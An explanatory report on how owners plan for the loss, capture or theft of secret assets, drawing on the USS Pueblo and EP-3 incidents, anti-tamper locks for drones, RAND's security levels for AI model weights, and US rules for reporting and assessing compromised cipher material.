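# Planning for the loss or capture of secret assets: recovery, damage control and disclosure

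## What kinds of secret assets can be lost, and what losing them means

A secret asset is something whose value depends on other people not having it. Governments own spy aircraft, nuclear weapons, cipher keys and tools for breaking into computers. Companies own designs, passwords and, more recently, the files that make up advanced AI models. Most security work aims to keep these assets out of the wrong hands, but owners also plan for failure. They may try to destroy or lock a lost asset, find out where it went, get it back, make it less useful to whoever has it, or warn the people endangered by the loss. The options depend on the asset. A navy can recover a bomb from the seabed, but the owner of a copied file can't be sure of getting back every copy. A bank can make a stolen password useless by changing it, an option that doesn't exist for a lost bomb.

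### Objects, replaceable secrets and secrets with no replacement

Somebody will usually notice when an adversary obtains a physical object, such as an aircraft or a weapon, because the owner no longer has it. The object may well contain other secrets. A surveillance aircraft has cipher keys in its radios, and anyone who takes it apart can study its design, so one incident can involve several losses that need different treatment.

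A thief can copy a key or password without disturbing the original, but the copy is valuable only for the access it gives, and the owner can revoke that access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and related software, did this in 2024 after finding that outsiders might have read credentials stored on one of its services. It revoked the access tokens among them and advised users to refresh any others at risk, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

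The loss of a design or an AI model is harder to remedy than the loss of a password. A thief can copy any of them easily, but the owner can't disable a stolen design or model, because it works without anything the owner controls. The owner can design a better aircraft or train a better model, which makes the stolen one less special over time but no less capable.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of a trained model with the loss of the know-how for building one. A developer can keep a trained model on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread over code, slides and the memories of staff, and some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A thief can use a stolen model at once. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to apply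 it, but that thief can apply it to every later model. Know-how can also lose its value within weeks if a competitor discovers the same trick independently.

### Loss, capture, theft and compromise

Loss, capture and theft are different events, though people use the words loosely. In a loss, the owner cannot find or reach the asset, and perhaps nobody else can either, as when a hydrogen bomb fell into the sea off Palomares, Spain, in 1966. In a capture, an adversary takes control of the asset, usually in the open, as North Korean forces did when they seized the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* and its crew in January 1968. In a theft, the thief generally hopes the owner will not notice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that used targeted phishing to get at the trade secrets of Google and other American companies.

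A secret is compromised when it is exposed to someone not entitled to it, even if nothing is missing. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a private key on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that the key gave access to at least 60 private models. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for exposed credentials, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who found it could query the models, which is less serious than having the models themselves. A careful owner treats such a key as compromised from the moment it is published, because it is nearly impossible to prove that nobody copied it.

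The distinction between loss and compromise matters for planning because the two do not always occur together. If the owner of a lost bomb recovers it before anyone else finds it, the bomb has not been compromised. A captured ship may have been completely compromised even if it is returned after a month.

### Four questions that decide what the owner can do

If the owner can get an asset back, it may be worth spending a great deal of money on a search or a negotiation. Recovery hardly applies to information, since a thief who hands over a disk may have kept a copy.

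The effect of a loss depends partly on whether the owner can make the asset useless to whoever holds it. Once the owner replaces a lost key, the old one can't open anything protected with the new one. A weapon with working locks may be of little use as a weapon, although an engineer can still learn something from its parts.

The effect of announcing a loss depends partly on whether the holder knows what it has. A fishing crew that nets an odd metal cylinder may not know, while an intelligence service that planned for a year to obtain it does. If the holder doesn't know, a public announcement by the owner can do harm by alerting it. Once the holder knows, silence hides nothing from it, but may still keep others from learning of the opportunity.

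An owner can pursue diplomacy or prosecution only if it knows who holds the lost asset. Otherwise, it has to prepare for the worst plausible holder.

| | Bomb on the seabed | Stolen cipher key | Stolen AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner get it back? | Yes, if its searchers arrive first | No, but it has little need to | No; deleting one copy does not account for the others |
| Can the owner make it useless? | In part, if the bomb's locks hold; the design stays exposed | Yes for new messages; not for old ones that the thief has recorded | Not once the thief has a readable copy |
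| Does the holder know what it has? | There is no holder until someone finds it | Usually | Almost certainly, if the thief went looking for it |
| Does the owner know who holds it? | Yes, while it watches the search area | Often not | Often not |

The word "readable" in the last column matters because the owner loses very little if a thief takes only an encrypted file and the decryption key stays safe. But a developer must decrypt a model to run it, and a capable attacker will look for the decrypted copy where the model runs.

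### What model weights are

A modern AI model turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds these through many layers, and uses the result to work out which word should come next. The model weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them automatically, adjusting them again and again over an enormous body of data until the model's predictions improve. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government licensing of advanced AI, the weights amount to a single computer file, and access to it is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

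The size of the file is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bytes each one occupies. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, two terabytes at two bytes, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte, a common form of compression. Developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate the size of a given model. RAND estimated that the leading models of 2024 were terabytes in size and expected them to grow.

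A terabyte is hard to move unnoticed only where somebody limits or watches what leaves the network. RAND counts the size of the file as an advantage for the defender, but a portable drive holds a terabyte, and a connection of one gigabit per second carries it in a little over two hours (8 × 10¹² bits divided by 10⁹ bits per second is 8,000 seconds).

The main reason to steal a model's weights is that making a model costs far more than using one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words). Those figures are from 2024, and the sums have since risen. Newsit, a Greek news site, now refers to investments of billions of dollars. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), though RAND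 thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model free of the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions.

A thief steals model weights by copying them, so the developer's file does not change, its customers get the same service as before, and an inventory would find nothing missing. Any evidence of the theft would be in access logs and records of network traffic, if the developer kept them and the intruder did not alter them.

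Distillation differs from stealing the model file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A rival can attempt it with access only to the teacher's answers, and gets an imitation rather than the owner's file. RAND still lists distillation among the attacks that developers should guard against.

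### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published what has become the usual scale for describing how well a developer protects its weights. After interviewing more than 30 experts, its researchers sorted hacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. They then set a security level (SL) for each class, based on what a system would need to withstand it. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has all the measures of SL1 to SL3.

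| Level | Whom it should stop | Scale of the operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals on opportunistic raids | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Staff use weights only through software that resists copying |
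| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

The insiders at SL3 are an exception to the sums in the table, because a disgruntled researcher has little money and few helpers but already has access.

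RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. In mid-2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that getting there would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

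RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation is to carry out a given attack, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the total risk. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 5 per cent and 20 attempts, that chance is about 64 per cent. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-class operations every year, though not all against one company.

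RAND's study deliberately leaves out planning to limit the harm after someone has stolen a model. Its security levels measure how hard a theft would be, so a developer could reach SL4 without any idea of what to do after one.

### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, stood at or just below level 3. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Some retellings state the claim more strongly. For example, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3 and omits the possibility that they are at it.

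One named source, Brianna Rosen, supports the harsher reading. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* that neither company had fully reached SL3 and that both were far below what defending against a state such as China would require. According to Newsit, Anthropic accepted that it must invest more against advanced state threats, and OpenAI said that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them. As relayed, these replies do not settle the matter, though neither company disputes the rating.

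The report is probably right about the rough position, but the number is less reliable than its precision suggests. RAND did not write its levels as a compliance standard, and they describe systems, so one company may well guard different assets at different levels. The small gap between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters more than it sounds, because protection against insiders begins at SL3. For higher levels, World Journal mentions disconnecting systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer staff access, all of which would slow the work of improving models.

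In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two, referring to Meta and Mistral. Both developers had given copies to outsiders before the files spread. In a later case, closer to theft, intruders at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, reached partly built models in October 2026, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). This short list may be incomplete, since many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

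## Destroying or locking an asset before it is captured

Denial means keeping an adversary from using a lost asset by removing, destroying or locking it. The people responsible usually have only minutes to do this and may also be trying to stay alive. The fullest public evidence on how such plans work comes from two American losses, the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and an EP-3 surveillance aircraft in 2001. Investigators questioned both crews at length. Each crew had destroyed far less than it was supposed to.

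### What a denial plan has to settle

The easiest measure is to limit what goes aboard to what the mission needs, because a crew doesn't have to destroy papers it left at home. The plan should also require the crew to leave behind an exact list of what it takes. People break these rules because operators like to have their reference books within reach, nobody clears out the files from the previous trip, and a full list is tedious to make.

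The plan then has to set the order of destruction, because without a list people destroy whatever is nearest. Size is a poor guide to priority, since a month of cipher keys fits in a small box, while a rack of radio receivers may contain nothing that an adversary couldn't buy. Anything the crew still needs, such as a radio, has to be left until last.

Destruction tools have to suit the material. A paper shredder won't destroy a hard disk, and equipment built tough enough for a warship will also survive heavy hammering. Throwing things overboard works only where the water is too deep for divers to recover them. Crews also need to practise destruction alongside other emergency drills, because a capture usually coincides with other emergencies.

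Somebody must have the authority to order destruction, and the others must know what to do if that person is dead, busy or out of earshot. Commanders have a strong reason to hesitate, because if they give the order and the danger passes, they have destroyed working equipment for nothing. A plan that depends on one person can easily fail. The pilot of the U-2 shot down over the Soviet Union in 1960, for example, did not set off the plane's destruct device.

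### The capture of USS *Pueblo*

The *Pueblo* was a 176-foot US Navy ship for intercepting radio and radar signals. In January 1968 it was working off North Korea's east coast, armed with only two machine guns and with no American ships or jets to protect it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*.

The USS Pueblo carried more than 500 secret documents and pieces of equipment. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) lists among them 58 technical instructions for signals intelligence (the interception and study of other people's transmissions), 37 technical manuals and 126 statements of what to collect. The ship had also copied about 8,000 intelligence messages from a fleet-wide broadcast, many of them about Southeast Asia and China, which had nothing to do with the voyage. It also carried four cipher systems, with their keys, operating instructions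 and maintenance manuals. Some papers were on no inventory, including 20 to 24 burn bags (sacks of secret waste paper) that NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment* lists from the crew's recollections.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had doubts about the mission. Early in 1967 it had told the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many Navy commands that North Korea might act against the *Pueblo*'s sister ship, USS *Banner*. The Navy sent the *Banner* anyway and nothing happened. Before the *Pueblo* sailed, a junior NSA analyst drafted a strident warning that recommended cancelling the patrol. According to Mobley, reviewers weakened the text as it went up the agency because the Navy controlled the mission and they didn't want to interfere. The message of 29 December 1967 listed earlier North Korean provocations but did not contain the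 word "warning", and it went to fewer recipients than the *Banner* message. It arrived during the holidays and had little influence, according to NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*.

Mobley thinks the same facts, better presented, would probably have stopped the mission or at least forced the military to reconsider its rating of "minimal risk". This is hard to know, because the Navy had ignored the more widely circulated *Banner* message, and the uneventful voyage that followed must have strengthened its confidence. Commanders in the region also assumed that North Korea would respect a ship in international waters, as the Soviet Union did.

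On 22 January two North Korean fishing vessels came within 100 yards of the *Pueblo*. By ten the next morning the North Korean navy was calling it an enemy ship over the radio, and from 12:05 pairs of fighters patrolled overhead. At 14:08 a submarine chaser received orders to move closer to the port of Wonsan before boarding, so the crew had around two hours from the start of the encounter. The ship's two Korean linguists were out of practice. NSA later judged that qualified linguists would have understood 20 minutes before the first shots that the patrol boats were manoeuvring to fire.

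The Pueblo's crew radioed for help and reported that they had not destroyed all the secret material aboard. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) reproduces these messages. No help arrived in time because American naval forces in the region were spread thin. Official investigators later found that too many agencies and commands were involved in the operation for anyone to control it effectively.

The crew of the USS Pueblo smashed cipher machines, burned papers and threw equipment into the sea. They had no training in emergency destruction, and the National Security Archive (2014) describes their equipment for it as inadequate. NSA concluded that perhaps 80 per cent of the documents and 95 per cent of the cryptologic equipment survived. The CIA reported in August 1968 that North Korean divers had recovered what the crew threw overboard, according to *The Cost of Capture* (2025), published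 by the naval history blog Station HYPO.

North Korea also captured the crew and held them until December. Its electronics experts questioned some of the communications technicians as many as 20 times, for hours at a time. Under brutal treatment, some explained how to operate the KW-7 cipher teleprinter and drew diagrams of another machine. NSA estimated that this saved the North Koreans three to six months of technical analysis. A destruction plan can't cover what the crew remembers, but telling crew members less beforehand limits what they can reveal.

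NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* notes that North Korea publicised other captured documents but kept the cipher material out of its propaganda. NSA inferred that the North Koreans understood the material's importance and wanted to conceal how much they had learned. Within days, an aircraft carried almost 800 pounds of cargo from North Korea to Moscow, according to the National Security Archive, but its contents remain speculative.

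### How bad the loss was, and who was to blame

In January 1969 NSA's director told a House subcommittee that the worst case he had described the previous February seemed to have come true (Banner, 1969, *Testimony of the Director Concerning the Pueblo*). According to another evaluation, quoted in DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, the particular documents were "not vital" and the US had probably limited the loss of individual messages, but the exposure of how the cipher machines worked was an intelligence coup "without parallel in modern history". North Korea also changed its own communications security, which made further interception harder.

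These assessments did not account for John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who had been selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union since 1967 without NSA's knowledge. A captured cipher machine and stolen keys are each of limited use without the other. Mobley raises the possibility that the Soviet Union combined them, but doesn't show that it did. American officials also presumed that the ship had destroyed its material for November and December 1967, as Navy directives required, so when the ship was captured, nobody reviewed the traffic from those months.

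A Navy court of inquiry recommended charges against the *Pueblo*'s captain, Commander Lloyd Bucher, partly for failing to protect the secret material. The Secretary of the Navy overruled it, and there was no court martial. According to Prados and Cheevers in *Spy Ship Pueblo*, a committee secretly appointed by President Johnson criticised the planning of the mission, but Defense Secretary Clark Clifford ordered its report destroyed. The foreword to NSA's own history, Newton's *The Capture of the USS Pueblo and Its Effect on SIGINT Operations*, cites failures to inform everyone who needed to know about the operation and to speak candidly when doubts arose.

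The House Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the U.S.S. Pueblo and EC-121 plane incidents* (1969) covered both the ship and an American surveillance aircraft that North Korea shot down in April 1969. The pairing makes sense because Mobley finds the same weaknesses in warning, military planning and command in both cases. An NSA memo on the *Report of the House Special Subcommittee on the USS Pueblo* shows that the inquiry created its own security problem, because anyone who read about the December warning would assume that its facts came from intercepted signals.

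The blame placed on Bucher seems excessive, at least regarding the destruction. He was responsible for preparing his crew, but others had decided what the ship carried and sent it out without suitable equipment or protection.

### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E over the South China Sea. The American aircraft, with 24 people aboard, fell about 14,000 feet before the pilot regained full control. He landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan. The collision was at 01:05 Greenwich time, the landing at 01:34, and the crew left the aircraft at about 02:00. They had 29 minutes in the air and about 26 on the ground to destroy secret material, but they spent the first few minutes preparing to bail out.

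The crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft, according to the Cryptologic Assessment Team's *EP-3E Collision* (2001), a secret report that became public through The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). This conclusion is convincing at least for the papers, though it is easier to reach in hindsight, because one group of operators had already packed theirs into satchels and then put the satchels in a cabinet.

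The aircraft carried far more than it needed. It had nearly a month's supply of cipher keys that would not take effect until well after the planned landing, along with material on Russia, India and the Persian Gulf. Portable computers held files that neither the crew nor the ground staff knew about, and the software included source code that nobody needed in flight. The crew had left an inventory in Japan, but it was so incomplete that investigators discovered some items only when they got the aircraft back.

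The crew had no shredder. Their best tool was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for escaping from a wreck, and they managed to destroy one laptop's hard drive with it. They spent most of their effort on screens and controls, which were easy to reach and break, while the signal processors behind them survived. Someone used the metal box of cipher keys as a hammer, but it sprang open and the crew had to gather up the contents.

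Only one of the 24 had ever taken part in an airborne destruction drill, and eight had no training in the subject. The squadron's written plan was aboard, with a checklist for each person, but nobody consulted it. The senior officer in the cabin decided there wasn't time to fetch it. He used the hatchet himself, so he lost track of what everyone else was doing.

The order to destroy also depended on where the aircraft would come down. Squadron rules required destruction before a landing in hostile territory or a ditching in shallow water. If the sea was deeper than 6,000 feet, the material could sink with the aircraft. The pilot first ordered the crew to prepare to ditch and begin destruction, then decided to land. Not everyone heard about the change, because the cabin was extremely noisy and most of the crew had unplugged their headsets. The officer in charge of the communications operators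 still expected to ditch and so decided against throwing anything out. A laptop full of signal-analysis tools was put in the galley undamaged.

The crew destroyed some things too soon. They cut off their own secure radio contact, and the pilots' emergency checklists disappeared along with the secret papers while the pilots were still trying to fly a badly damaged aircraft. After landing, an officer remembered the frequency of one satellite radio, and the crew were able to reach their commanders partly because they had forgotten to erase the radio's encryption device.

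The Cryptologic Assessment Team rated the damage to overall American signals intelligence against China as low, meaning the US could recover with a normal effort. It rated the damage to collection by aircraft and similar platforms as medium, meaning recovery would need a concerted effort. The team assumed that China fully exploited everything it got, so the ratings probably don't understate the damage from the known material. They are less reliable for unknown files. The team also wrote only three months after the landing and acknowledged that the real effects might take years to appear.

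A separate Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance, CBS News reported, but it also recommended destruction drills. The assessment team called the protection of secrets poor, but its broadest criticism was of the organisations that had sent the crew out. The Navy knew that Chinese fighters were flying closer, and the US government had complained to the Chinese government in December 2000, but nobody had given crews instructions for a forced landing in China.

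### Why the cipher machines did less harm

Sixteen cipher machines remained on the EP-3, but their loss did little damage because the crew had zeroised them all, erasing the secret keys from their memory. Zeroisation in these machines writes ones and zeros several times over every place that held the 128-bit key. The assessment team considered it completely effective.

The machines were also less important than the keys. When NSA issues such a machine, it assumes that an enemy will eventually get one, so its designers make the security depend on a key that normally changes every day. NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment* had already stated this principle in its account of the *Pueblo*. After the Hainan landing, the US replaced almost all the exposed keys within 15 hours.

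The paper keys and codebooks were the weak point. The crew threw about 95 per cent of them out of the aircraft, but tore up the rest by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. American experts showed that they could reconstruct keys from such scraps, and China kept some of the scraps. The squadron owned an electronic device that could have held the keys and erased them almost at once, but hadn't put it on the aircraft.

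The eavesdropping equipment had no comparable protection. The policy relied on people to guard it or destroy it, and when they did neither, China could read what was inside. The assessment team recommended designing this equipment, too, on the assumption that an adversary would obtain it. The team mentioned encryption as one promising method, since it would make a lost laptop's contents useless.

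### Locks for machines with no crew

A drone or a ground robot has nobody aboard to destroy it. In 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that looked largely intact. Such a machine needs a lock that works without human help, and the usual starting point is encrypted storage. The computer keeps its files in scrambled form and needs a key to read them, so erasing the key makes the files unreadable. Overwriting one terabyte at 500 megabytes per second takes about 33 minutes, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and can be erased in a fraction of a second.

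The key is often stored in a tamper-resistant chip. The chip either uses the key internally without releasing it to the rest of the computer, or releases it only after checking that nobody has altered the software. Some chips erase the key when their sensors detect drilling, light or unusual voltages. A well-equipped laboratory may still defeat these defences, especially if it has many chips to practise on, for example because its country has shot down hundreds of identical drones.

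In US defence policy, this kind of protection is called anti-tamper. Weapons programmes should identify the technology that would do most harm in an adversary's hands and build in measures that prevent or delay its extraction. Delay is often the realistic goal, and it can be enough: if a component will be obsolete in four years, a lock that holds for five will protect it.

Locks cannot fully protect an AI model on a device that must start up and run offline, because the device has to contain everything needed to run the model: the weights, the software, and the key that decrypts them. Someone who captures the device in working order can run the model by switching it on, without breaking any encryption. Reading out the weights is harder, and some processors make it harder still by decrypting data only inside the chip. The owner can also keep one of the required components off the device, but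 the device then cannot run the model until that component is supplied.

| Where the owner keeps the model and key | Captor finds the device switched off | Captor finds it running | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted model on the device | Can copy the weights | Can copy the weights | None |
| Encrypted model, with the key in a chip on the device | Can switch it on and use the model, or attack the chip | Can use the model and try to read the memory | Extra hardware; harder repairs |
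| Encrypted model, with a key loaded before launch that vanishes when power fails | Has a file it can't read | Can use the model and try to read the memory | A brief power cut ends the mission |
| Model on a distant server | Has no model | Can send questions until the owner cuts access | A jammed radio link stops it working |

A key that is erased when the device loses power suits a drone that flies one way and crashes, but not a robot that has to restart by itself in the field.

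### What captured drones have given away

Ukraine regularly takes apart Russian weapons and publishes some of what it finds. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes an attack drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in the Sumy region in June 2025. It contained an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer suited to AI and video processing. *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* (UNITED24 Media) reports that the flight controller, power supply and navigation system were the same as in the earlier model. An examiner who has seen the older drone can concentrate on the new parts.

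Another drone, the V2U, also had a Jetson Orin but only one satellite-navigation module. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reported that the Ukrainian examiners thought it probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. A Russian pilot could also steer it through its modem, but the modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian telephone company, which Ukraine can act against on its own networks.

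Other conclusions are more tentative. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered drone with a camera, a computer and no visible control antenna. Ukrainians inferred from this that it might navigate and choose targets without a human. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence identified 35 electronic components in Russia's new S-71 Monokhrom cruise missile, including a Jetson, which the agency said "may indicate" the use of AI.

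This caution is sensible because a Jetson can run many kinds of program. Finding one in a weapon shows that the weapon could use an AI model, but not what the model does. An examiner could learn more by showing images to a working unit and noting which ones it treats as targets, or by looking for decoys that fool it.

The public findings mainly cover parts and what can be inferred from them. Ukraine wants other governments to stop the supply of foreign components, so it has reason to publicise them, but it also has reason to keep quiet about any weakness it finds in the software. The lack of public detail about the models is therefore weak evidence that Russia protected them well, just as North Korea's silence about the *Pueblo*'s cipher machines did not reassure NSA.

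### Designing for capture, and the cost of erasing by mistake

It seems right to design cheap, expendable systems on the assumption that an adversary will capture them. The *Pueblo* and EP-3 cases support this, and the argument is stronger when many copies of a system are in use. Suppose 500 identical drones crash where the enemy can collect them, and a self-erasing mechanism works 98 per cent of the time. Ten wrecks will still have readable models, and the enemy needs only one. Erasure is therefore a poor way to protect something all the drones share, though it can protect a secret that is different in each one, such as its radio key.

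However, the owner can't make a captured model useless by changing a key, as it can with a cipher machine. Assuming capture is therefore mainly a reason to limit what goes aboard, and to keep any model that is too valuable to lose off expendable devices. A drone that has to recognise vehicles can use a small model trained for that job, and the owner can keep its most capable models, the training data and any passwords for other systems off the drone.

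Expensive locks may not be worthwhile for such a drone, particularly if they make it heavier or harder to repair. They may be easier to justify for a field computer that holds names of informants or plans for the next month, because losing it could do serious harm even if the computer was cheap to buy.

Automatic erasure also has drawbacks. If it goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of 10,000 flights, it ruins 100 missions, and a crew that has seen this happen may disconnect it. An adversary can also trigger it deliberately. Anyone with a jammer could disable a drone that erases itself whenever it loses its radio link, and examiners attributed the V2U's reliance on its camera to Ukrainian jamming.

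Erasing a device does the most damage when it holds the only copy of something, such as a day's recordings or a model that technicians have adjusted in the field. People will then hesitate to erase it, perhaps for too long. After the Hainan landing, the assessment team recommended that ground staff keep exact copies of all electronic media before every mission. Such copies make people less reluctant to erase the originals, and if the crew fails to do so, investigators can tell from the copies what the adversary has.

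## Noticing a loss, reporting it and assessing the damage

The US Navy knew almost at once that its EP-3 was on Hainan, but most owners learn of a loss later. A document can be missing from a safe for months before somebody wants to read it, so owners rely on routine checks to discover losses. They then need a procedure for reporting the loss, finding out what happened and assessing the damage.

### Inventories and handovers

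An owner can find losses by checking the assets against an inventory. If the inventory is right and the person counting looks at the actual objects, a loss can stay hidden only until the next count. The recipient at a handover can also notice a loss by checking the contents before signing for them.

American agencies don't have to keep an inventory of every secret document. *Safeguarding*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires records such as inventories and lists of copies only where locks, technical measures and controls on staff are not enough to deter and detect unauthorised access. A safe holding Top Secret material needs an extra safeguard, such as an inspection every two hours or an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes. Copies need the same protection as the original. Recipients must inspect classified material for tampering and promptly acknowledge anything marked Secret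 or Top Secret.

Cipher material gets closer accounting, because one small item may protect thousands of messages. Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), two people must sign or initial for each piece of key tape they destroy, and record the date. If a required record of destruction or transfer is missing, the Navy counts the material as lost, even if a clerk clearly remembers burning it. Without this rule, a thief could empty a safe and everyone would assume that a colleague had destroyed the contents, much as American officials presumed that the *Pueblo* had destroyed its older keys.

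### The first report and the inquiry

The basic American rule on lost secrets is section 2001.48 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who knows that classified information has been, or may have been, lost or exposed must immediately report the circumstances to a designated official. Because the rule covers possible losses, the person doesn't have to prove anything before reporting. In the Defense Department, the report goes to the head of the local activity and its security manager, according to the checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2026). Nuclear licensees with a security clearance for their facilities must report a suspected theft of classified information within one hour and confirm the report in writing within 30 days, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports*.

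If the lost information concerns another agency or a foreign government, section 2001.48 also requires the agency that lost it to tell them what happened, though it normally won't tell a foreign government about the weaknesses that allowed the loss. The agency must hold an inquiry, correct what went wrong and establish the degree of damage to national security. Each agency decides how to run its inquiry. It must also notify the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, of certain violations, including those that involve large amounts of information, may attract significant public attention or point to a systemic weakness. If a prosecution is likely, it must coordinate with the Justice Department.

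The procedure for cipher material is much more detailed. The fullest public version is the U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995), on communications security (COMSEC), which is no longer in force. A later edition, *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000), kept a guide to evaluating incidents, and the Navy's 2017 manual has similar deadlines for the first report.

| What is at risk | Air Force, 1995 | Navy, 2017 |
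|---|---|---|
| A key in current use | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| A key due to take effect within 15 days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| A key due later, or one already replaced | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Most other incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The deadlines reflect how much harm a delay can do. An adversary can read more messages with every hour that a compromised key remains in use. If the owner has already replaced the key, its loss exposes only old messages, and reporting it a day earlier won't protect them.

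The first report should contain the facts others will need to judge the case. For material lost at sea, the U.S. Air Force wanted to know the position, the water depth, whether the containers were weighted, which foreign vessels were nearby and whether an unfriendly country could salvage anything. For an aircraft crash, it wanted to know whether the site was in hostile territory and how soon anyone had secured it.

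People who lose something are tempted to search for another day before admitting it. To counter this, the U.S. Navy manual advises against disciplining anyone for reporting an incident, unless that person caused it through wilful or gross neglect. An investigation already under way does not excuse a late report. Staff who find a hidden recording device must report it promptly, without discussing it nearby or otherwise alerting the people who planted it.

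A preliminary inquiry then establishes what is missing, who last saw it and who could have reached it. Under the 1995 Air Force instruction, the unit's commander appointed somebody with a suitable clearance and no stake in the outcome, who had to finish the inquiry before taking leave or other duties. This person gathered facts but did not decide whether a compromise had occurred. The controlling authority, the organisation that managed the key, usually made that decision. This separation is sensible because the unit that lost the key has an interest in a finding that no harm was done.

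### Three verdicts on cipher material

The U.S. Air Force instruction allowed three findings. "Compromise" meant that the material was irretrievably lost, or that there was clear proof an unauthorised person could get at it. "No compromise" required clear proof that no unauthorised person could. "Compromise cannot be ruled out" meant that somebody could have obtained the material, but there was no clear proof either way.

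The first verdict didn't require evidence that anybody had read the key. It was enough that a stranger had access to it, for example by spending ten minutes alone with it. A key that staff lost and later found also counted as compromised, unless they could be sure that it had been in safe hands throughout. The usual example of the third verdict was a person with access to keys who disappeared without permission but left no sign of theft or defection. The unit then had to immediately inventory everything that person could reach. If a key was missing, the verdict became "compromise" and the controlling authority had to replace the keys.

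The instruction separated the verdict from the decision to replace a key. An authority could replace keys as a precaution after the first report and still conclude later that there had been no compromise. Under a verdict of either "compromise" or "cannot be ruled out", it could decline to replace the key if replacement was unwarranted or impractical.

In both cases, the owner usually has good reason to replace the key. Replacement is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that an adversary has the key, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of replacement and *L* is the harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new key costs $20,000 to distribute and would prevent $5 million of harm. The owner should then replace the old one if there is more than a 0.4 per cent chance that an adversary has it. If investigators cannot rule out that an adversary has the key, the probability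 will normally be higher than that.

Waiting for better evidence seldom helps, because an adversary who has copied a key will try to hide the copying. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *COMSEC Access Briefing 2021* (2021), for people who handle cipher material, warns that a weakness at any point may expose everything the system protects and that this loss "may never be detected".

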